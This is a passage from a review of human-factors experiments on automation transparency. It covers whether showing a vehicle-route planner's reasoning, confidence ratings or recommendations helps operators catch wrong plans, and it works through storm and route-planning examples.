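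Bhaskara reports that participants who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the announcement. Adding the age of the report removed most of this benefit, and participants who saw both did not do significantly better than those who saw only the announcement. The three groups did not differ in how often they rejected good recommendations or in how long they took to choose a route. Seeing the reason seems to have made participants less complacent, but also seeing the report's age seems to have made them more complacent.

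Wright and co-workers thought the report's age made the situation ambiguous. If a report of fog was an hour old, the fog might have lifted, or it might still be there and nobody had sent an update. RoboLeader didn't help participants decide which was true. The age of a weather report is the kind of information Chen and colleagues wanted on a level 3 display, although they suggested marking how reliable the report was. A busy operator can act on a warning that the report is too old to rely on, but would still have to interpret a bare timestamp.

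Participants' ratings of the software in this experiment were also a poor guide to how well they chose. Those who saw only the reason accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, yet they gave the software the lowest scores for trust and usability. Those who also saw the age of the report gave the highest trust scores. The trust scores differed only slightly, so they are weak evidence that transparency lowers trust, and they do not support using trust as a measure of good choices.

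In an earlier study by Wright and co-workers, participants had to guide soldiers along one of three routes using as few resources as possible. In one experiment, the display made no difference to the resources used. In the other, participants used less fuel when the display gave reasons. Adding predictions increased fuel use again, though not to the level of the basic display, and battery use did not differ. Participants also spent longer at each checkpoint with the fuller displays.

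Predictions were more useful when people had to follow what a machine was doing. In an experiment by Selkowitz and co-workers with the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that accompanies soldiers, participants were better able to understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate its future state when the display included predicted outcomes. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. The participants were not choosing between plans, however, so the experiment did not test whether predictions would improve their decisions about the robot's advice.

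A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and co-workers, in which more transparency lowered both the correct rejection rate and sensitivity, is much harder to reconcile with the IMPACT results. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* likewise notes that in some research, more transparency made people use advice less accurately because it biased them towards agreeing with the advice.

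In this invented example, a fuller display makes operators more likely to accept recommendations but worse at telling good plans from bad ones. Suppose that with a simple display they accept 85% of right recommendations and reject 70% of wrong ones, and that with the fuller display they accept 88% and reject 50%. Their c moves from −0.26 to −0.59. If only c changed, d′ would stay at 1.56, and they would accept about 91% of right recommendations and reject about 58% of wrong ones. They do worse than that on both counts, and d′ falls to 1.18.

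### What could explain the differences

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, provide the broadest check on these results. They searched for experiments in safety-critical fields and ended up with 17 out of 1,575 articles. About half of the 17 concerned military tasks, and eight used the SAT model. Overall, the evidence favoured transparency. It looked promising for both situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The two-plan task involves both of these.

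The review supports showing operators more than a bare recommendation, but it records only whether each outcome improved, declined or stayed the same, so it gives no average size for the effect. It includes only peer-reviewed work, which may favour studies that found an effect, and leaves out technical reports, which defence laboratories often publish. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that later research on managing uninhabited vehicles also supports showing operators more. Even if the overall trend is positive, particular displays can still make people's choices worse.

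Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "transparency" to mean different things. In addition to reasons, Mercado and colleagues displayed uncertainty, Stowers and colleagues displayed forecasts and then uncertainty, and Wright and colleagues displayed the age of a report. Calling all of these "high transparency" makes the results look more contradictory than they are. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention an earlier review that had the same difficulty, because researchers had interpreted the SAT levels differently and so displayed different information.

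It probably matters more whether the added information relates to the planner's mistake. In the coastal-base mission, an on-screen note that the planner gave speed priority over coverage would expose the mistake to anyone who remembered the commander's message. A forecast that Hawk will arrive four minutes before the slower aircraft would be accurate but would make the wrong plan look better. Both would count as more transparency. Relevance could explain why showing uncertainty helped in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, if it drew attention to questions that the outside information could settle, but nobody has shown that this was the reason.

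Explanations can also work as arguments for the recommendation. A planner can list reasons for Plan A even when Plan A is wrong, and the more it lists, the stronger the case may seem. Operators who spend time reading those reasons may also pay less attention to messages that contradict them. That would produce both the greater readiness to agree and the lower sensitivity. Giving the reasons for and against both plans equal prominence could reduce this risk.

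An online experiment with 180 people offers some indirect support for this idea. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that explanations that informed people's decisions had a more positive effect than explanations that steered them towards a particular choice. Explanations at the most basic level of situation awareness led to better performance, while those at the next level increased trust. The task was not vehicle planning, so the results only hint at how operators would behave, but this is another case where the explanation that raised trust was not the one that most improved performance.

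Layout may also matter. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that results varied with how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. An icon that fades when a vehicle is unsuitable adds almost nothing to read, whereas a paragraph giving the same information competes with the map and incoming messages for the operator's attention. The convoy participants were also in a harder position than those in the IMPACT experiments. In one of the two convoy experiments, all they knew about the alternative route was that the software recommended it, so they could not compare the two routes properly.

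An experiment to separate these explanations would have to add reasons, forecasts and uncertainty independently, not always in the same order, and vary the source of the planner's mistakes. If the planner lacks a commander's message, the reasons it displays can still be accurate, and the operator can see what is missing. But a planner with an outdated map will display a false restriction as one of its reasons, probably with the same icon it uses for a real one. The operator needs evidence from outside the planner to catch that error.

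## Checking the recommended plan against the evidence

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have built a version of the two-plan task in which an operator can check a recommendation completely, because the screen shows everything needed to work out the right answer. They call the planner the Recommender. Operators on real missions rarely have all the information they need, but the task lets researchers specify exactly what a check consists of and which mistakes it can find, and measure how often people find them.

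### The Recommender task

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2023) describes a screen with a map, a search area and two vehicles, each an aircraft, a ground vehicle or a boat. A line marks each vehicle's route to the area. Beside each vehicle are three figures, which the researchers call its capabilities: the time it needs to get there, its discoverability (how easily others could spot it) and the fuel it would use. Lower is better for all three. Another window shows the importance of each capability as a percentage. The Recommender offers the vehicle it rates best as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and the operator picks one.

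The map also has four hazard symbols, such as a thunderstorm. Each symbol has a letter beside it for the capability affected and a number for the size of the effect, which can help or hinder a vehicle. A hazard counts only if it lies on a vehicle's route, and up to three of the four do on any mission. An alerts window lists the same hazards as text.

Each mission comes with a written statement that does not affect the answer. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), who used the same task in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, explain that they set the weights for each mission in advance and that the Recommender has no part in choosing them. Participants therefore have no reason to question the priorities, and they do not have to remember a commander's message as participants in the IMPACT experiments did.

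A vehicle gets the full weight of each capability on which it leads, however small the lead. With weights of 45, 45 and 10, a vehicle scores 90 if it leads on both heavy capabilities and 55 if it leads on one of them and the light one. This is cruder than multiplying each score by its weight, since arriving a minute earlier adds as much to the total as arriving an hour earlier. It also means that a mistake in the planner's figures matters only if it changes which vehicle leads on a capability.

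A full check has five steps:

1. Read the weights. If one capability has a weight of 80, it decides the answer and the operator can ignore the other two. With weights of 45, 45 and 10, all three can matter.
2. Find the hazards on each vehicle's route and disregard the rest.
3. Recompute. Add or subtract the effect of each hazard, see which vehicle leads on each capability, and total the weights.
4. Compare the results with the planner's figures.
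5. Choose the vehicle with the higher total, even if the planner reached the same answer from wrong figures.

An operator who has finished step 3 already knows which vehicle to choose. Comparing the results with the planner's figures shows where the planner went wrong, which is useful if the same fault might recur. The comparison can also replace most of the recomputing. In this task, the planner makes mistakes only by omitting a hazard or getting its effect wrong. If every hazard on a route appears in the planner's working with the right number, the recommendation must be right, and the operator can accept it without adding anything up.

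That shortcut requires a display that shows how the planner reached its result. The simplest display in these experiments shows only the weights, as larger or smaller rows in a table. A medium version labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each capability and adds bar graphs of the planner's final figures. The fullest version also marks each hazard the planner has counted with a symbol above the vehicle's bar, along with the amount added or subtracted. It outlines the better vehicle's bar in green.

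### One storm and four faults

In an invented mission that illustrates the check, the operator must choose between an aircraft and a boat. Time and discoverability each have a weight of 45, and fuel has a weight of 10. A storm on the aircraft's route adds 14 minutes to its flight.

| Capability | Weight | Aircraft | Boat | Leader without the storm | Leader with the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
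| Time | 45 | 20, or 34 with the storm | 26 | Aircraft | Boat |
| Discoverability | 45 | 30 | 35 | Aircraft | Aircraft |
| Fuel | 10 | 50 | 40 | Boat | Boat |
| Total, aircraft to boat | | | | 90 to 10 | 45 to 55 |

The aircraft wins easily without the storm. If the storm is included, the boat arrives first and takes the 45 points for time from the aircraft, which makes the boat the right choice by 55 to 45.

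The planner can mishandle the storm in several ways. The table assumes that the operator has the fullest display.

| Fault | Aircraft's time in the planner's figures | Planner's totals, aircraft to boat | Recommendation | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner omits the storm | 20 | 90 to 10 | Aircraft (wrong) | The map has a storm on the route, but the graph has no storm symbol |
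| The planner adds 4 minutes instead of 14 | 24 | 90 to 10 | Aircraft (wrong) | The map gives 14 and the graph gives 4 |
| The planner adds 10 minutes instead of 14 | 30 | 45 to 55 | Boat (right) | The map gives 14 and the graph gives 10 |
| The storm is missing from both the map and the planner | 20 | 90 to 10 | Aircraft (wrong) | Nothing unusual, because every display is consistent |

Without the storm, the aircraft would be six minutes faster than the boat, so the planner will recommend the boat as long as it adds more than six minutes to the aircraft's time for the storm. Mistakenly adding 10 minutes still leads to the right vehicle, but adding 4 leads to the wrong one. In that second case, the medium display would show only a final time of 24 minutes for the aircraft, and the operator would have to add 20 and 14 to discover that it should be 34.

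An operator who rejects a plan at the first sign of a mistake would choose the worse plan when the planner adds 10. The figures are wrong, but rejecting the recommendation means sending the aircraft into the storm. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft included such harmless mistakes in 10% of the missions on which the recommendation was right, to stop participants from choosing Plan B whenever they noticed an error. Outside the laboratory, a harmless mistake would still be worth reporting, because the same error could lead the planner to pick the wrong vehicle on the next mission.

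It is much worse if nobody has reported the storm, because the operator can follow all five steps perfectly and still choose the aircraft. The planner's output is the same as when it omits a storm that is on the map: a time of 20, totals of 90 to 10, and no storm symbol on the graph. The operator can catch the omission of a mapped storm only because the map shows it.

### Evidence that does not share the planner's fault

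An operator can therefore catch a planner's error only with evidence that does not share the planner's fault. More displays do not necessarily provide more evidence. The map and the alerts window both show the storm, but if they get it from the same weather feed, a failure in that feed will remove the storm from both.

The planner's bar graph explains what it did with its inputs. Someone with a correct map can use the graph to spot an omission or a bad sum, but it can't reveal a storm that nobody reported. It can still help the operator decide what to check. If the aircraft's lead depends on a flight time of 20 minutes with no bad weather, the obvious check is to ask someone near the route about the weather.

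Evidence can share some systems with the planner and still help check its plan, as long as the fault the operator is checking for would not have corrupted both. For example, a mechanic's message can correct an out-of-date record of a vehicle's condition even if it arrives over the same network as the planner's data, because the network didn't cause the error.

The next table applies the rule to some faults that a planner for real vehicles might have.

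| Fault | Can the operator catch it from the planner's screen alone? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted hazard or bad sum | Yes, if the map is right | The map, the vehicles' original figures and some arithmetic |
| Stale data, such as a weather report from before the storm | No, though the report's age may give grounds for doubt | A newer report from another source |
| Shared sensors, where one faulty sensor supplies both the map and the planner | No, because all the figures are wrong in the same way | A different kind of sensor, or a person on the spot |
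| Spoofed positions, where false navigation signals make a vehicle report the wrong location | No, because its icon, route and arrival time all fit the false location | Radar, a camera or a sighting that does not rely on those signals |
| Wrong weights, which do not match the commander's order | No, unless the order is also on the screen | The order itself |
| Unstated goals, where something matters that nobody gave the planner | No | Knowledge of why the commander wants the mission done, or a question to the commander |

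Position errors can be hard to spot because the arithmetic is still correct. Suppose the planner handles the storm correctly and recommends the boat by 55 to 45, but false signals have made the boat appear closer than it is. If the boat really needs 38 minutes and the aircraft needs 34, the aircraft will arrive first and is the better choice by 90 to 10. An operator who recomputed the result from the figures on the screen would get the same wrong answer. Position errors can also occur without enemy interference. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, who study software that advises ships on avoiding collisions, name rough seas and imperfect location and heading data as causes of bad advice in real use.

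Wrong weights can also reverse the recommendation. If the commander's order implied weights of 60 for discoverability, 30 for time and 10 for fuel, the aircraft would win by 60 to 40 despite the storm. Only an operator who had read the order would know that the weights were wrong.

When a goal is unstated, the operator's own knowledge may be the only evidence to check a plan against. *Supporting human-agent communication for explainable planning in spatial-temporal planning problems* describes an exercise in which participants planned surveys using a model of a real wind farm. The researchers told them that one vehicle was old and had a limited battery, and asked them to reduce the distance it travelled while still completing the mission. Without that information, participants would have had no reason to object to a plan that sent the old vehicle a long way.

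The operator can also receive limits before the mission and check the plans against them. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants searched an agent's proposals for violations of constraints they had already received. This works well for limits that someone thought to write down, but it doesn't help the operator catch violations of unwritten limits or find a better plan that the planner never showed.

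Evidence from outside the planner can also be misleading. In the first experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students steered a simulated ship with advice from a program called Caskade. They had learned the maritime rule that a ship giving way should pass behind the other one, which in these scenarios meant turning right. They followed Caskade's advice 82% of the time when it correctly advised a right turn, but only 61% of the time when it correctly advised a left turn. The rule came from outside Caskade, but Caskade had already taken it into account, and on the left-turn missions safety and efficiency outweighed it.

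The students' compliance with left turns had been lower still, at 48%, in an earlier version of the task in which Caskade's calculation did not include the rule. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to including the rule and telling people so. The comparison is between separate experiments, so it is not conclusive. But an operator does need to know which factors the planner's calculation includes as well as which it omits. Otherwise, the operator may reject a good plan because of a factor it already includes.

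### How often people catch the mistakes

Gegoff and colleagues tested 193 non-experts on 120 missions each. They first completed 20 missions without the planner, to learn how to work out the answer by hand. Half then used a planner that was 65% reliable, and half used one that was 90% reliable. In each group, about half had the medium display and the rest had the fullest one. The researchers did not give participants the exact figure, but described the planner as either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" though not perfect. Participants had up to a minute to decide, and after each mission they learned whether the plan and the planner's information had been right.

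Participants had to judge the plan and the information separately, choosing one of three answers: accurate information and Plan A, inaccurate information and Plan A, or inaccurate information and Plan B. Accurate information and Plan B was not an option because accurate information always produced the right plan in this task. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, by contrast, only outside information could make a recommendation wrong. Together, the two experiments cover finding a flaw in the planner's working and noticing information the planner lacks.

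Participants scored a hit only if they chose Plan A when it was right and also correctly judged whether the information was accurate. If the planner added 10 minutes for the storm instead of 14, someone who chose the boat but called the information accurate would not score a hit, though most experiments would count one. This strict definition excludes a lot of lucky agreement, but it also means the hit rates are not directly comparable with those from the IMPACT experiments, where participants only had to accept the right plan.

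The definition of reliability was also strict, since a mission counted as reliable only if both the plan and the information were right. A planner with 65% reliability therefore recommended the right plan in more than 65% of missions if some of its errors in the information left the plan right.

The fullest display raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94. It also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and reduced participants' reported workload. These results are consistent with participants taking the shortcut of comparing numbers instead of recomputing them. The display made the most difference when the planner was less reliable. With the medium display, the hit rate was lower with the less reliable planner, but with the fullest display, the planner's reliability made no significant difference to the hit rate.

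Gegoff and colleagues conclude that showing the working protected people against disuse, which means rejecting correct advice. That is plausible but hard to be sure of, because under the strict definition, the hit rate falls in the same way whether a participant rejects a right plan or accepts it but misjudges the information. The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that the two planners' missions differed in some important way, by repeating the analysis on the 90 missions that were identical for both planners. The effects were the same or sometimes stronger.

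The fullest display did not improve the correct rejection rate. Among people who had it, the rate was 0.76 with the less reliable planner and 0.65 with the more reliable one. So when the planner was usually right, people accepted about a third of its wrong plans, even though the display showed both the correct map and the planner's mistaken working.

The gap between 0.76 and 0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers planned this comparison in advance and report a p-value of 0.02, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.04. Across all four groups, neither reliability, the display, nor their interaction had a significant effect on correct rejections. The more reliable planner also gave inaccurate information on only 12 of the 120 missions, so each person using it saw at most 12 wrong plans.

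With the more reliable planner, people who had the medium display rejected 67% of wrong plans and those with the fullest display rejected 65%, so the fullest display did not make people noticeably worse at catching a reliable planner's mistakes. It may have helped with the less reliable planner, and people may have lost that benefit when they had less reason to use the display, but the experiment can't establish this.

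Other experiments with the task give stronger evidence that showing the working helps people accept right plans more than it helps them reject wrong ones. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested 131 students with a planner that recommended the wrong vehicle on a quarter of missions. The students rejected 72% of the wrong recommendations with the simplest display and 73% with the fullest. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, combined six of the team's experiments and found the same pattern. Fuller displays raised hits, sensitivity and agreement bias, but did not significantly change correct rejections.

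This is surprising, because a missing storm symbol ought to be easier to notice than an error hidden inside a total. The reason may be that the fullest display shows the planner's conclusions as well as its working. If the planner omits the storm, the graph has no storm symbol, but it still has a green outline around the aircraft's time, and the table labels the aircraft "better". Someone using the simplest display has to work out the leaders from the map, so they can't copy the mistake. This is a guess, because the experiments did not separate the working from the conclusions. A display that showed which hazards the planner had counted, without marking a winner, would be a good test.

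In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment, one group of 64 students got 84% of their practice missions right without the planner, taking about 14 seconds each. Their hit and correct rejection rates imply that they then chose correctly about 82% of the time with the planner and the simplest display, in about 12 seconds, and about 86% of the time with the fullest display, in under 11 seconds. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75%. The practice missions came first, so the students would probably have improved at working by hand as well.

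The planner therefore saved time but added little accuracy. People could check its answer because they could work it out themselves in 15 seconds. If a plan assigned five vehicles to several sites each, the operator could still look for hazards on the routes and compare them with the planner's working, but could not recompute the answer.

Checking is also harder when it depends on judgement instead of arithmetic. In the second ship experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 56 students had to judge from the movement of two ships which turn would leave more room, with no map of correct answers to consult. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, following Caskade 75.3% of the time when it was right and still 56.6% of the time when it was wrong.

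### Why people check a reliable planner less

Checking a reliable planner less can be rational. The theories of monitoring that Gegoff and colleagues draw on assume that people choose what information to look at based on what they expect to gain from it and the time and effort needed to get it. Suppose a check takes 15 seconds and always detects a wrong plan when there is one. If one recommendation in three is wrong, the operator spends on average 45 seconds checking for each wrong plan found. That rises to two and a half minutes if one in ten is wrong, and to 25 minutes if one in a hundred is wrong. The operator might put some of that time to better use. Whether the check is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a wrong plan would do and how often checking leads the operator to reject a good one.

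Participants' decision times are consistent with this account. Correct decisions took 14.3 seconds on average with the more reliable planner and 17.2 seconds with the less reliable one, and were fastest when participants had both the more reliable planner and the fullest display. However, Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether people had stopped looking at the planner's working or had looked at it without understanding it. To find out, they suggest tracking eye movements, or covering parts of the display so that people have to uncover what they want to read.

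If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they should check more when a mistake would be more serious. The evidence is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar task in which people stood to lose more of their bonus for choosing the wrong vehicle on high-risk missions. They verified the advice more often on those missions and rejected more of the wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same incentive with 73 students and found no effect on accuracy. Losing part of a bonus is much less serious than losing a vehicle or a life, so we can't infer much from either result about how people would behave on a real high-risk mission.

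Reducing checks makes sense only if the operator has a good estimate of how reliable the planner is under the present conditions. The participants in these experiments found out after every mission whether the planner had been right, but an operator in the field may never find out. A good record may also come from easy missions. A planner that always ignored storms would make no mistakes during a month of calm weather, which would give the operator reason to stop checking the forecast before the first storm arrived.

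Telling people to be careful does not seem to solve the problem. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in the planner was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not improve their accuracy. A more specific prompt might work better. For the storm mission, the planner could show that it would no longer choose the aircraft if the flight took more than six minutes longer than expected. The operator would then need to confirm only the weather on the aircraft's route, and could ask someone who was not relying on the planner's map.

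## Recommendations, confidence ratings and detail on request

Before considering a warning about a plan's weak point, a designer has to decide whether the planner should recommend a plan at all, whether the display should show the planner's confidence, and whether the planner's working should stay hidden until the operator asks for it. Each of these choices could make people check more or less carefully, and experimenters have tested all three.

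### Whether to recommend a plan

People who already have an answer have less reason to work one out for themselves. If the display showed the planner's figures for both vehicles without recommending a plan, the operator would have to use those figures to choose, and might notice that a storm was missing. But the planner is usually right, so hiding its recommendation would deprive the operator of useful information.

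Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, compared the two arrangements in the Recommender task. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommended vehicle appeared larger than the other, with a yellow outline, and was the right choice on 82.5% of missions. The students were split into three groups that saw different information. One group of 46 had only the map, the alerts and the weights. Another 48 also had bar graphs of the planner's final figures, and the remaining 48 had graphs that showed which hazards the planner had counted. The graphs were shown both with and without a recommendation, and contained the same sorts of mistake in both cases.

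After choosing a vehicle, students who were shown graphs had three seconds to mark the planner's information as accurate or inaccurate. The information was inaccurate on about a third of missions, but only about half of those errors were large enough to make the planner favour the wrong vehicle.

Students chose the right vehicle more often with a recommendation (89% of missions) than without one (85%), and they made correct decisions faster (16.1 seconds instead of 17.4). Accepting every recommendation would have been right on 82.5% of missions, so the students and the planner together did better than either alone.

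Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at judging whether the planner's information was accurate, getting it right on 94% of missions instead of 93%. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than one extra correct judgement in 60 missions. Students without a recommendation also reported a higher workload with graphs than without them, while those with a recommendation did not. Gegoff and colleagues take both results as signs that people examined the information more closely when they had to decide for themselves. They are probably right, but the closer examination did not lead to better choices.

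The researchers had expected the graphs to help more when there was no recommendation, but the results suggested the opposite. With a recommendation, students who had graphs chose correctly on 91% of missions, significantly more often than students without graphs. Without a recommendation, students with graphs chose correctly on 86%, which was not significantly better than students without them. A significant benefit in only one condition doesn't establish that the benefits differ, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between them (p = 0.28). The results therefore don't show that extra information works only alongside a recommendation, though the paper comes close to saying so. A safer conclusion is that removing the recommendation did not make the graphs more useful.

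One reason may be that hiding the recommendation leaves most of the planner's influence in place, because the student still relies on its figures. If the planner omits the storm on the aircraft's route, the aircraft still has the shorter bar for time. A student who reads the bars and adds up the weights will reach the same wrong answer the planner would have recommended.

The overall averages could also hide harm. Suppose that recommendations raised the share of right choices from 86% to 93% on missions where the planner was right, but lowered it from 80% to 70% where the planner was wrong. With a planner that is right 82.5% of the time, the average would rise from 85% to 89%, as in the experiment. This split is invented, but it shows that a designer who wants people to catch bad plans needs to examine the missions where the planner was wrong separately before concluding that a recommendation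 is harmless.

### How a suggestion shapes what people consider

The students had only two vehicles to choose from. When there are many possible plans, an early suggestion can also affect which ones people consider. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* by asking 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute simulated flights around storms.

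Ten pilots sketched their own routes from one navigation point to the next, while the computer worked out fuel, altitude and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. Every pilot handled the same four flights in the same order.

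The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who agreed with the computer. Agreeing meant taking the computer's route on the first and third flights, and going round the storm on the same side as the computer's route on the other two. The pilots who could only sketch never saw a computer route, so their figures show how many would have chosen that way unprompted.

| Flight | The computer's route | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
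|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Best on time and fuel | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Slightly quicker, but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the first flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of the ten who sketched kept further from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues attribute this to sketching, which required pilots to zoom in on a navigation point to draw the next leg. At that scale, it was obvious that turning early would take the aircraft close to the forecast storm, which led pilots to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of those who had a computer route looked at it on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm, and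 accepted it. Four of the pilots who sketched, but none of the other 20, also worked out routes on both sides of the storm.

The second flight shows that people who plan by themselves can choose a worse route. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, into headwinds, and used about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes than the northern route required. Three of the ten had never looked at the winds. The computer's route search did not account for the winds either, but the shortest route within the limits on turbulence and rain went north, and all but one of the pilots who could use its suggestions went north too.

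The researchers designed the third flight to make the computer fail. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two storms, though the gap could easily have closed. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion took this route, compared with one of the ten who only sketched. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an account of the same study, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That is a strong claim for a difference of three pilots. By an exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about 30% of the time even if the designs had no effect.

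Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out routes of more than one kind in detail, compared with five of those who only sketched and three of those who could request a route. But several pilots with the suggestion then rejected the western route only because it had moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route because they had no other. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" a shallow label, because it suggests that people didn't look for alternatives, when they did look but compared them badly.

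This mistake is particularly easy to make when choosing between two plans. An operator who finds one fault in Plan B has, in effect, accepted Plan A without looking for faults in it. Asking operators to consider the alternative would not prevent this, because the pilots did consider it and still made the mistake. Making operators apply the same test to both plans, such as what happens to each if the forecast is wrong, would probably help more.

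Pilots can also choose badly without the suggestion. One pilot who only sketched chose each navigation point in turn, never compared east with west, and arrived at the same poor eastern route. Another went all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should show the best route of each kind, for example the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and leave the pilot to compare them. On the second flight, this would have shown the fuel and time for a northern and a southern route side by side. However, they warn that people may fixate on the routes they are shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor. They also suggest a map that hides or dims any stretch of route with more turbulence than the pilot will accept, which would narrow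 the search without proposing a route.

A designer could also delay the recommendation until the operator has had time to form a view. The experiments described here did not test this. In the first of two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants saw the map and the weights for six seconds before the recommendation appeared, but every mission began that way, so there were no missions without the delay for comparison. The vehicles' figures were also blank during those six seconds, so participants could not have worked out the answer.

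### Stating the planner's confidence

A recommendation alone doesn't show how confident the planner is in it. If the display also stated that confidence, operators could spend their time checking the doubtful recommendations and accept the others quickly. The experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* was motivated by this hope.

The 131 students in the study each completed 200 missions, 100 with the simplest display and 100 with the fullest, and had 25 seconds for each decision. The planner was right on 75% of missions. For 67 students, every recommendation was labelled either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They had learned in training that the first meant 90% confident and the second 60%, and the labels were accurate. The other 64 saw no labels.

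The labels made no overall difference to hits, correct rejections, sensitivity, decision time, workload, trust or usability. But the students did use them, because on missions with the lower label they rejected more of the wrong recommendations and also more of the right ones, took longer to decide and reported a higher workload. Their agreement bias changed a great deal between the two labels, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The two labels were about equally common, so the extra caution with the lower label roughly cancelled the extra agreement with the higher one.

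The labels could not improve sensitivity by themselves because they gave only the odds that a recommendation was right. An operator who sees "somewhat confident" knows that four in ten such recommendations are wrong, but not which ones. The researchers assigned the labels at random within each group of right and wrong recommendations, so a lower label was unrelated to the storm or traffic that might have misled the planner.

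The label also does not seem to have helped indirectly, by prompting people to examine the planner's working when it was most likely to be wrong. If it had, the fullest display should have been especially useful on missions with the lower label, but it was not. Students spent more time on those missions, but the extra time did not make them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

In an earlier experiment, confidence information did help. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied 30 instructor pilots who used software to detect and deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half knew only how reliable the software was overall, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the software's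 accuracy better.

The difference probably comes from what the confidence levels meant. In the icing experiment, the software was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. The next table shows the best response for someone who can go only by the confidence level, assuming that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right response.

| Experiment | Confidence | Advice that is right | Best response | Right choices in 100 |
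|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | High | 90% | Accept | 90 |
| Vehicles | Lower | 60% | Accept | 60 |
| Icing | High | 89% | Accept | 89 |
| Icing | Low | 25% | Reject | 75 |

In the vehicle experiment, a person with no other evidence should accept the recommendation under either label, because even at 60% the recommended vehicle is the better choice. In the icing experiment, low confidence was a good reason to do the opposite of what was advised. If both confidence levels were equally common, accepting all the advice would give 57 right choices in 100, and rejecting only the low-confidence advice would give 82. Some pilots adopted that rule, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. It was a good rule on average, though it made them reject the quarter of low-confidence advice that was right.

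People in the vehicle experiment had other evidence, because they could check the map, so the labels could have helped them a little. On the standard model, an operator with a sensitivity of 1.67, like the one in the first worked example of signal detection, can make about 84 right choices in 100 with the best fixed level of suspicion. Adjusting that level perfectly to each label would raise the total to about 86. Someone who adjusted too much or too little would gain less, or nothing, so it is not very surprising that the students gained nothing measurable.

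The icing pilots could also correct a mistake. Those shown updated confidence ratings were more likely to reverse their first response if it did not work. But an operator who has sent the wrong vehicle may not find out until it is too late to send the other.

Other experiments have also had mixed results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes work by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from a computer. It made no difference whether the computer expressed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1. By contrast, alarms that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high" helped in some studies by Wiczorek and colleagues. Participants in those studies also had a second task, so they may have had more need of a quick guide to which alarms deserved attention.

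A real planner's confidence ratings might be much less accurate than the labels in the experiment. In the storm mission, a planner that accounted for the storm would favour the boat by only 55 to 45, while one that missed it would favour the aircraft by 90 to 10. If the designers based the confidence rating on that margin, the rating would be higher when the planner was wrong. A rating based on the planner's own calculation can reflect only the uncertainties included in that calculation.

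Stating the specific doubt usually helps the operator more than a general confidence rating, and the display that raised correct rejections in the IMPACT experiment by Mercado and co-workers did this. An operator who reads "This plan assumes the fog has lifted" can check that assumption, rather than searching the whole plan for a problem as they would have to if the display showed only "Somewhat confident".

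### Showing the detail only on request

A display that always shows everything can be cluttered, and operators may learn to ignore most of it. Letting them ask for more detail might avoid both problems. Tatasciore and colleagues also thought that people who chose to see the planner's working would be more likely to read it properly. They tested this in two experiments, with a planner that was right on 80% of missions.

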